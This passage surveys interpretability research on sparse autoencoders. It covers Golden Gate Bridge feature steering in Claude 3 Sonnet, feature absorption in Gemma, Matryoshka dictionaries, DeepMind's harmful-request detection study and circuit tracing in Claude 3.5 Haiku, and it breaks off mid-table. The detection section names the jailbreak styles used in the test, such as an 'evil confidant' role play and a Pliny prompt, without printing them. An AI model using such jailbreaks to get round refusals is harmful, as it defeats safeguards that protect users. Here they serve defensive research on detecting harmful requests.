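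One outside reader of the paper's charts pointed out that, by this same rating, the typical passage that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The team was not very worried about weak activations, because strong ones affect the model's behaviour most and rounding the weakest down to zero barely harms the reconstruction. That is a reasonable defence of the label for strong activations, but anyone who uses the feature as a detector should count only activations above some threshold.

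The researchers steered Sonnet by holding the feature at ten times its highest observed activation at every token. When asked about its physical form, Sonnet normally replies that it has none. Anthropic reported in its announcement that the steered model instead answered "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself" and brought up the bridge in reply to almost any question. The company briefly let the public talk to this version.

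Templeton and colleagues labelled the feature from text that activates it, then steered with it on text that doesn't, so the steering is separate evidence for the label. However, they usually had to push features beyond their normal range to get interesting results, perhaps because related features normally activate together and they were raising only one. When they raised a feature to around 100 times its normal maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

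Testing more abstract features required more careful near misses. One feature in the smallest dictionary fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It could have been a feature for Python, for typing errors or for this particular mistake, so the team tested each possibility. The feature fired on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other errors that involved no misspelling. When the researchers turned the feature up on correct code, Sonnet produced an error message. When they forced it to a large negative value on the faulty code, Sonnet gave the result the program would have had without the mistake.

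The team had picked its main examples because they were easy to label. To test ordinary features, it had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activations on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Few of the features were copies of neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

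### From the bridge to its neighbours

Researchers usually find a feature's neighbours by comparing directions using cosine similarity, which is d_i · d_j when both directions have length one. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

The bridge feature is close to features for Alcatraz, the prison island in San Francisco Bay, and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. Anthropic's announcement also lists nearby features for Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in the city. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County, all elsewhere in northern or central California, are further from it. Features for tourist destinations with no geographical connection to the bridge, such as the Médoc wine region in France and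 the Isle of Skye in Scotland, are further still.

The same measure works between dictionaries, because all three describe the same residual stream. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, which is the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had seen. The larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features nearby that resemble nothing in the smallest, so a larger dictionary can add new subjects as well as divide existing ones.

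The features near an immunology feature form several clusters, including one for people with weakened immune systems, one for particular diseases, and one for vaccines and other techniques. A cluster for legal and social immunity lies farther away, and a researcher studying the medical features would find it by exploring outwards.

Looking at a feature's neighbours is a good way to start investigating it, but it does not reveal a circuit, because two features in the same layer can point in similar directions without either affecting the other. Similarity also does not measure what the model does with the features, so it cannot explain how Sonnet gets from Kobe Bryant to Sacramento.

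### Which concepts get a feature

A complete dictionary would have a feature for everything Sonnet knows. To test whether their dictionaries were complete, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a phrase naming a concept and noted the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each feature, and a person then judged whether any label specifically identified the concept or some part of it.

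Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. The team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in its largest dictionary. Sonnet therefore seems to represent the others too, but the dictionary has not separated them into their own features.

The team next tested chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. They counted how often each name occurred in text like the autoencoder's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature, and rare ones seldom did. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

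If the same rule held for the boroughs, a borough named once in 2 million tokens would very likely have a feature in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest. A borough named once in 100 million tokens would probably have no feature in any of them, and a dictionary would need roughly 100 million live features to include one. The counts are rough, since a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. Sonnet's training text was also very similar to the autoencoder's, so the test doesn't show which of the two a concept needs to be common in.

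If a search finds no feature for a concept, the dictionary may still represent that concept through a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### What the dictionaries miss

The boroughs test checks whether any feature exists for a concept. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a follow-up that measured how much of a concept one feature covers. For each of the four main examples in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to test. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not activate on most of the passages that scored 9 or 10. The brain sciences feature missed a technical passage on the growth of nerve fibres, and the tourist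 attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

The original labels were evidently too broad. On some passages that the brain sciences feature missed, the team found another feature that fires near the word "brain", much as separate features had covered different parts of Arabic. But the researchers could not cover all the clear cases by combining features, which they took as a possible sign that the dictionaries had missed part of what Sonnet represents.

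Olah calls the missing features "dark matter" because researchers can infer that they exist but can't observe them. The largest dictionary has features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah supposes that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a leading model might take billions or even trillions of features. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, cites estimates from hundreds of millions to billions. These figures are little more than informed guesses. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total and did not know how they would recognize a complete set.

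The computation needed to train a dictionary grows faster than its number of features, because a larger dictionary also needs more training text. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed to finish training on GPT-4 grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. A dictionary 100 times larger would then need about 20 times as many tokens and about 100 × 20 = 2,000 times as much computation. They expect this trend to break, since each feature would eventually have almost no examples to learn from. If each feature instead needs a fixed number of examples, as Templeton and colleagues consider likely, the tokens grow in proportion to n, and the same dictionary would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as much computation. The Anthropic team thought that finding all the features in every layer of Sonnet with the methods it had then would take much more computation than training Sonnet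 had.

A dictionary also loses some of what the model was doing. The reconstructions for Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. To find out how much such losses matter, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction from their largest dictionary. By a common measure, the model kept 98.2% of its performance. That measure compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole residual stream to zero, which wrecks the model, so a reconstruction can score high and still do serious damage. Suppose the normal loss is 2, the loss with the stream at zero is 12, and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2. The score is 1 − 0.2/10 = 98%, even though a rise of 0.2 is large for a strong language model.

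Gao and colleagues preferred to measure the damage by how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as the damaged one. The result was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. This figure is for replacing one layer, and replacing several at once could do more harm.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still cites this figure to show the size of the problem, and tries to narrow the gap by slightly adjusting the language model so that it works better with the reconstruction. The drawback is that the features then describe a slightly different model. To reduce the compute that very large dictionaries need, researchers at MIT and Oxford developed the Switch autoencoder, which sends each input to one of several smaller expert networks instead of through the whole dictionary. Templeton and colleagues had suggested this approach. However, Tian and colleagues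 found that features in larger dictionaries tend to be less sensitive.

Anthropic reissued its paper in May 2026, two years after the original. In the abstract, Anthropic still describes the set of features as incomplete and adds that the team lacks rigorous ways to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

Even a complete dictionary for one layer would leave other obstacles, and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper named several. The model may spread one feature over several layers, so that no single layer contains all of it. Features in the attention layers may overlap too. Superposition also produces stray weights between unrelated features, which make circuits hard to trace. The paper repeated the warning of Bricken and colleagues that there would be too many features to read. In July 2024 Olah argued in a short essay, "The Next Five Hurdles", that progress on superposition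 had been good enough to start considering the problems that came after it.

### The engineering effort

The paper has 26 authors, and much of their work was on software. In Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, the team, then 18 people, predicted that engineering would be one of the main bottlenecks and advertised openings for at least five senior engineers.

One problem was shuffling the activations, which the team has to do because an autoencoder that sees them in their original order can learn patterns that come only from the order. This was trivial at first, when the data fit on one graphics processor. By the time of the one-layer model, the team had 100 billion activation records, or 100 terabytes. It had split the shuffling among many jobs, but each job had to read the entire dataset, which took hours and later days.

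The solution is to shuffle the data in passes. Each job shuffles its own share and splits it into 100 piles. The first piles from all the jobs are then combined, as are the second piles, and so on, which leaves 100 smaller sets to shuffle. The jobs repeat this until each pile fits in one machine's memory. With the sizes in Anthropic's example, two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle 1,000.

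Collecting the top examples was also difficult. The team used 100 million tokens, so a complete table of activations for the largest dictionary would have more than three quadrillion entries, nearly all of them zero. The team split the work into jobs that each covered one slice of the text and one group of features, and kept only the strongest examples and a random sample of the others. Another round of jobs merged these lists. Because the text surrounding the examples was scattered across the dataset, the team had to add a step to gather it efficiently.

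Anthropic also says that many research ideas do not work out, so the team builds proper infrastructure only for those that do. One failed idea was a different sparsity penalty, based on the tanh function, to stop the autoencoder from understating the strength of active features. It improved the team's numerical measures but made the features harder to interpret, and the researchers never found out why. Conerly persuaded colleagues to keep re-running a standard set of autoencoders, partly to catch code changes that had worsened the results without anyone noticing.

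## Checking labelled features against known answers in Gemma

Anthropic's researchers could not check their dictionaries against a list of the concepts that Claude 3 Sonnet represents, because nobody has one. For some properties, however, researchers know the right answer before they look inside a model. They can tell whether a word starts with S, for example, and they can write requests that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, and researchers inside and outside the company used it to check features against known answers like these.

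### A feature for words that start with S

A language model receives each token as a single unit, without its letters, so it has to learn spelling from its training text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) prompted Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words, with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They recorded the residual stream at each word and used it to train a linear probe for every letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes w · x + b from the activations x, and a result above zero counts as a yes. Training fits the weights w to labelled examples, so whoever builds a probe has to know what to look for.

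The researchers then looked for the learned feature whose encoder direction was most similar to each probe's. Usually one or two features were clearly more similar than the rest. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, number 6510 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, an average of specificity and sensitivity that is high only if both are, was 0.81. No dictionary's letter features did as well as the probes. Letter features tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in dictionaries with few active features per token, and the reverse in dictionaries with many.

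Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classifies it correctly. Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so almost anyone would label it "the word short", but its direction also points slightly towards "starts with S". Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

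To see whether the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues ablated features and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. On "short", ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was evidently getting the S from feature 1085, the feature for the word. The researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

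### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "the word short" as (0, 1). Then "sun" gives the activations x = (1, 0), ignoring whatever is specific to that word, and "short" gives (1, 1), because it has both properties. Two dictionaries can rebuild these activations perfectly:

| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
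| Direction of feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of feature 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Activation of feature 1 | ReLU(x_1) | ReLU(x_1 − x_2) |
| Activation of feature 2 | ReLU(x_2) | ReLU(x_2) |
| Activations on "sun" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2λ | λ |

On "short", the dictionary without absorption adds (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dictionary with absorption gets the same result from feature 2 alone, so feature 1 can be inactive. If 20% of tokens are other words starting with S and 5% are "short", the average penalty is 0.20λ + 0.05 × 2λ = 0.30λ without absorption and 0.25λ with it. Both reconstruction errors are zero, so training favours absorption however small λ is. Chanin and colleagues prove that every partial step from the first dictionary towards the second also lowers the penalty.

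Designers usually fix every direction at length one, so absorption reduces the penalty by less, but it still reduces it. The penalty for feature 2 on "short" is then 1.41λ, as it was for the combined feature for "the" in physics text, which is still less than 2λ. Gemma Scope's training penalizes the number of active features, which absorption reduces from two to one whatever the lengths of the directions.

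The researchers also trained a small autoencoder on artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, more general feature, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature but still recovered the two unrelated ones. In a version where the general feature varied in strength, the autoencoder's unit for it often fired weakly, for example at 0.22 instead of 1, rather than not firing at all. Some of the weak activations that researchers tend to dismiss as noise could therefore be partly absorbed features.

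Neither top examples nor samples of weaker activations can reveal any of this, because feature 6510 doesn't fire on "short" at all, and nobody would notice one word missing out of thousands. The top examples of feature 1085 are all variants of "short", which fits a label that doesn't mention the S. To find the gap, a researcher has to start from a list of words that begin with S. Such a list is easy to make, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a text can be deceptive.

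Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, which is often harmless. For example, one Gemma dictionary has separate features for a lowercase "l" and a capital "L" at the start of a word, and a researcher can find both and combine them. With absorption, a feature fails to fire in places that its label gives no reason to expect. The Arabic feature in Anthropic's one-layer model may be an earlier example of absorption, since it did not fire on "al-" when another feature did.

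Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones for Llama and Qwen models, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature has a much larger effect than the rest. The count also stops at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved information about the letter to a later token, and ablating features at the word's own token has little effect.

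### Dictionaries that protect the general feature

Bussmann and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, has its features in a fixed order. It is trained to rebuild the activations as well as possible from the first few features alone, and also from larger groups, each containing the previous one, up to the whole dictionary. The loss is the sum of the errors from all the groups.

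Suppose the smallest group in the example above contains only feature 1. On "short", the group's best reconstruction is (1, 0), which has a squared error of 1. If feature 1 doesn't fire, the group returns (0, 0) and the error is 2. Not firing still lowers the sparsity penalty by λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so absorption reduces the total loss only if λ is greater than 1 (assuming all the groups count equally). In an ordinary autoencoder, absorption reduced the loss for any λ above zero.

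*HiPACE* (2026) gives a more general argument, which assumes that the first feature lines up with the general concept. Training then uses a specific feature only if doing so reduces the squared error by more than λ. A heavy penalty would therefore remove specific features instead of general ones. The assumption may not hold, because the average activation mixes the general concept with the specific ones.

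On artificial data, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered general features that ordinary ones absorbed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes results for Gemma 2 2B on SAEBench, a set of standard tests. There, the Matryoshka design substantially reduced absorption and reconstructed the activations about as well as its competitors. The design needs more computation, however, and separate training runs do not reliably produce the same features. DeepMind nevertheless used a Matryoshka loss for the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

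A Matryoshka dictionary still doesn't show which specific features belong under which general feature. Researchers can pair features whose directions are similar, but *Tree SAE* (2026) found that such pairs don't always consist of a general concept and a special case of it. The paper proposes learning the links between general and specific features during training.

Absorption may be only part of the problem. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variance. The result shows that good reconstruction is little evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, although artificial data may be a poor imitation of a language model.

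### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more practical test of whether learned features could help to detect users who ask a model for something harmful. The team expected classifiers built on features to do better than linear probes on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that separates the training examples by something other than harmfulness. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to make this mistake.

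The team worked with Gemma 2 9B, in the version trained for chat. To make the task harder, it added jailbreaks to many of the harmful requests. These are texts meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. It also wrapped harmful-looking text in harmless instructions, such as counting the words in it. The unfamiliar data differed from the training data in every respect:

| | Training data | Unfamiliar data |
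|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| Harmless requests | Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions | Requests that only sound harmful, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Two role plays, a "cocky genius" and a string of optimized text | An "evil confidant" and a prompt by the jailbreaker Pliny |
| Harmless instructions | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals, or list synonyms |

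The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. They scored each classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Classifiers that used a single learned feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a classifier fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

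To test whether the autoencoder was losing relevant information, the team trained linear probes on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the Gemma Scope dictionary, this lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The autoencoder therefore fails to reconstruct some of the information that carries over to new jailbreaks, but this loss cannot fully explain why single features performed poorly. The team also suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, and that accidental patterns may have features as clear as those for real patterns.

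The features did help the team in an unplanned way, by revealing accidental differences between the two training sets. One feature separated the sets very well because it responded to question marks, and Alpaca contained questions while the harmful examples were all instructions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned them, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders.

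Kantamneni and colleagues had compared probes on a much wider range of datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Learned features sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The researchers also found a simpler way to spot accidental patterns, by reading the texts to which an ordinary linear probe gave the highest scores. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they worked hard on the alternatives.

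### Do well-labelled features steer better?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing learned features, so a feature supposedly represented each one. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. The detection test also included near misses, in which a related word appeared in a different sense.

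For steering, a judge model gave each output 0 to 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. These are the averages for the main methods:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | – | 0.615 |
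| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Learned feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Learned feature, chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a simple method that subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average activation on texts with it. The resulting direction detected concepts far better than the labelled features did, and it steered the model somewhat better.

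Choosing features by their performance on the training examples instead of by their labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. So the dictionary usually contained a feature that could detect the concept, but it was not the one whose label matched. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the low scores. Even so, the better-chosen features detected concepts only about as well as counting words did, which suggests that many concepts were easy to recognize from vocabulary alone.

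Better detection didn't make the features better at steering. The linear probe is a clearer example, with one of the highest detection scores and one of the lowest steering scores.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features also steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with a detection test like EleutherAI's and steering with the AxBench score. They then compared every pair of autoencoders, counting +1 if the more interpretable one also steered better and −1 if it steered worse. The average over the 4,005 pairs, known as Kendall's tau, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared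 with 50% expected by chance.

The link was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, which had about 50 active features per token and a tau of 0.54. At about 520 active features, tau was −0.22. But each figure comes from only 15 autoencoders, and the negative one could easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues next selected the features that changed the model's next-token predictions most when amplified. This improved steering by about 52% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to around zero. However, their diagram of the procedure shows that they calculated this correlation using the gain from selection. Autoencoders that steered badly at first had more room to improve, so the near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The study also compares whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the features with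 accurate labels in a single autoencoder steer better than the rest.

Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from Gemma Scope by labelling features with tags written by people, and found that sparsity made little difference. They also found cases where the AxBench judge gave no points for a concept that was plainly in the text. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking a label than in a product.

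### Why DeepMind changed course

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind called the harmful-intent result disheartening, but it would not have changed their plans on its own. They gave more weight to its agreement with other findings. Kantamneni's group had found little advantage in using autoencoders for probing, Wu's had found none in using them for steering, and others had reported poor results when using them to remove knowledge from models. Most positive results that included a fair comparison came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team also listed known faults such as absorption, low sensitivity and weak activations that nobody could interpret. It argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, finding convincing uses for them should not have been so hard.

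The team therefore worked less on improving autoencoders and said that the field had probably invested too much in them. It still expected them to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and cited Matryoshka training as a hopeful sign that researchers could fix some of the faults.

Neel Nanda, the team's leader, told 80,000 Hours later in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", a boring technique that works. In December the team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and now chose problems that seemed important for the safety of advanced AI, measuring progress on tasks that stood in for those problems. The team recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

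This was more a change of priorities than a break with autoencoders. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same year, and Smith and Nanda supervised another project that used autoencoders. Anthropic has continued to work on the method itself. In June 2026 it called autoencoders a valuable tool and described a new version that works on averages over whole turns of a conversation.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, for example, would have struggled to do so for their theories, especially if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

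### What decoded features are for

A reader of the March report argued that the harmful-intent test was unfair because it began with a human concept and clean labelled examples, which is close to the ideal task for a linear probe. The model may have its own concept that overlaps heavily with the human one but differs from it. A feature for the model's concept would do worse on the benchmark but be more informative about the model. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether features describe the model, though someone who needs a filter for harmful requests has good reason to prefer the probe.

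Wu and colleagues point out that every method that beat the labelled features needs someone to name the concept first. When someone can, the examples cost less than a cent per concept in AxBench. An autoencoder costs far more, but it produces candidate concepts that nobody named in advance. In one case, researchers tracing the causes of a model's misbehaviour found something unexpected this way.

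A member of the DeepMind team replied to readers that autoencoders are best seen as a form of clustering. In this view, they give a useful first impression, but people have to correct their odd omissions and boundaries. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labelled examples will probably test it better. The team did not yet know whether autoencoders even suggest better hypotheses than methods that take less effort, such as questioning the model.

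Samuel Marks thought that discovering the unexpected accounted for only about 35% of the value of interpretability. He saw more value in cases where people know what worries them but cannot collect examples that isolate it. For instance, it is hard to distinguish a model that gives the answer it believes from one that gives the answer it thinks a person believes, because the two answers often agree. In one experiment, Marks and his colleagues corrected a classifier that relied on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. They removed the learned features related to gender without using any examples labelled by gender. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words also works well, and Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought. He still considers the general argument sound, but it lacks a demonstration on a problem that simpler methods can't solve.

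Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher and co-author of AxBench, has sharply criticized autoencoders but rejects talk of a crisis in interpretability. He estimates that repeating the computation used to train Gemma Scope would cost more than $200,000. In 2024 he complained that the field was converging on autoencoders without a record of successes, and in 2026 he argued that the retreat was just as hasty. He compared it to concluding that carpentry is useless after finding that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves.

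Potts thinks interpretability researchers worry about their methods and setbacks more than anyone else in AI because they are still working out their goals. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, who carried on without declaring a crisis after reports that apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data. He also points out that researchers had been trying to reverse-engineer large models for only about four years, when one might expect it to take 40 or even 400. He concedes that if the purpose is safety, it makes sense to aim for smaller successes sooner.

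## Following one feature to the next in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, the same month as DeepMind's report on harmful requests, Anthropic published two papers that used learned features for a different purpose. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described a way to calculate how much each feature contributes to every later feature on a given prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model.

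The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet covered a single layer, so they could show that the Kobe Bryant and California features both affected the answer "Sacramento", but not how one led to the other. This problem hardly arose in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used a new kind of dictionary, called a transcoder, to trace connections between learned features through the MLPs of small language models. Anthropic's method builds on theirs.

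### A copy of the model made of features

A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. With autoencoders, tracing a feature in one layer to a feature in the next requires going through the MLP's neurons, and how they respond to one feature depends on everything else they receive. A transcoder uses features in place of these neurons, so a researcher can trace the connection without them.

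Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP in that layer and in every later one. If x_k is the residual stream at layer k, the features in that layer have the activations

a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

and the predicted output of the MLP in layer m is

y′_m = D_1m a_1 + D_2m a_2 + … + D_mm a_m

Here E_k is the encoder for layer k, and D_km holds the directions that the features of layer k write into layer m. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions, summed over the layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

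Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. In tests on a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The tests excluded the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

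The researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study. They run the original model and add the difference between each MLP's real output and the copy's prediction as an error term. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values in the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms or trace what caused them.

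### From one feature to the next

Once the attention patterns are fixed (along with the model's rescaling steps), the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The contribution of a source feature s to a later feature t is then a product:

contribution = a_s × w_st

Here a_s is the source's activation and w_st is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. The total input to t is the sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms.

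Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" has a threshold of 2.5 (all numbers here are made up). It receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and −1 from an error term. The total is 4, so the feature fires. The total would be 1 without the Texas feature and 2 without the capitals feature, so the "Austin" feature needs both to fire.

An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so the team prunes the graph by estimating how much each node influences the output. It ignores the signs and scales the contributions entering each node so that they add up to 1. In the example, the Texas feature's share is 3/6. Multiplying the shares along a route gives the strength of the route, and a node's influence is the total over all its routes. If the "Austin" feature supplies 60% of the input to the answer, and the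 Texas feature supplies another 20% directly, the Texas feature's influence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. With all the shares in a matrix P, the totals over routes of every length are

B = P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The team keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. This usually cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth and the number of connections to about one in 500. What remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

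### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku assigns a 98% probability to "Austin" as the next word after "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text, without representing Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in the pruned graph by hand and sorted them into groups, which they call supernodes. They looked at the text that makes each feature fire, the tokens it promotes and its connections in the graph. These are some of the features they found:

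| Group | What makes the features fire | What the features promote |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Four respond most strongly to the word "capital", and others to the same idea in several languages | Not used for the label |
| Texas | Various subjects connected with the state, such as its law and government | Not used for the label |
| Say a capital | One often fires just before the name of a country's capital, though the tokens it promotes look unrelated | Another promotes a range of US state capitals |
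| Say Austin | One fires on landmarks in central Texas | The same feature promotes "Austin" most strongly |

The landmark feature's effect on the output puts it in a different group from the Texas features, with a different place in the circuit. Someone who read only its top examples would probably have grouped them together.

The features in a group differ from one another. The law feature belongs with the other Texas features because its legal meaning is irrelevant to this prompt, but that meaning could matter in a question about a Texas court. Grouping also makes up for feature splitting. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that fired on all of them. They tried grouping features automatically by their directions or connections, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues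 accept that grouping by hand is subjective and probably loses information.

The labels can also be wrong. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run all of them and see exactly when each feature fired. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. One feature that had seemed to respond to sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is an earlier step in the calculation. Labels for features related to Texas or the many kinds of refusal can't be checked this way, because there is no complete list of cases to run.

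The grouped graph has two main routes. In one, the Dallas features, with some help from features for "state", activate the Texas features. In the other, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. Both routes raise the probability of "Austin", partly by activating the "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, so the copy uses the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

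### Replacing Texas

To test this account in Haiku itself, the researchers set each group of features in turn to minus twice its normal strength. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and Haiku named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they inhibited the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed active and Haiku's most likely answer was "Texas", at 66%. Inhibiting the "state" features made little difference, and "Austin" stayed at 91%.

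They then replaced Texas with somewhere else. From the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", they collected the features for California. They returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues did the same with four other places:

| Features activated | City in the prompt they came from | Strength | New answer | Probability |
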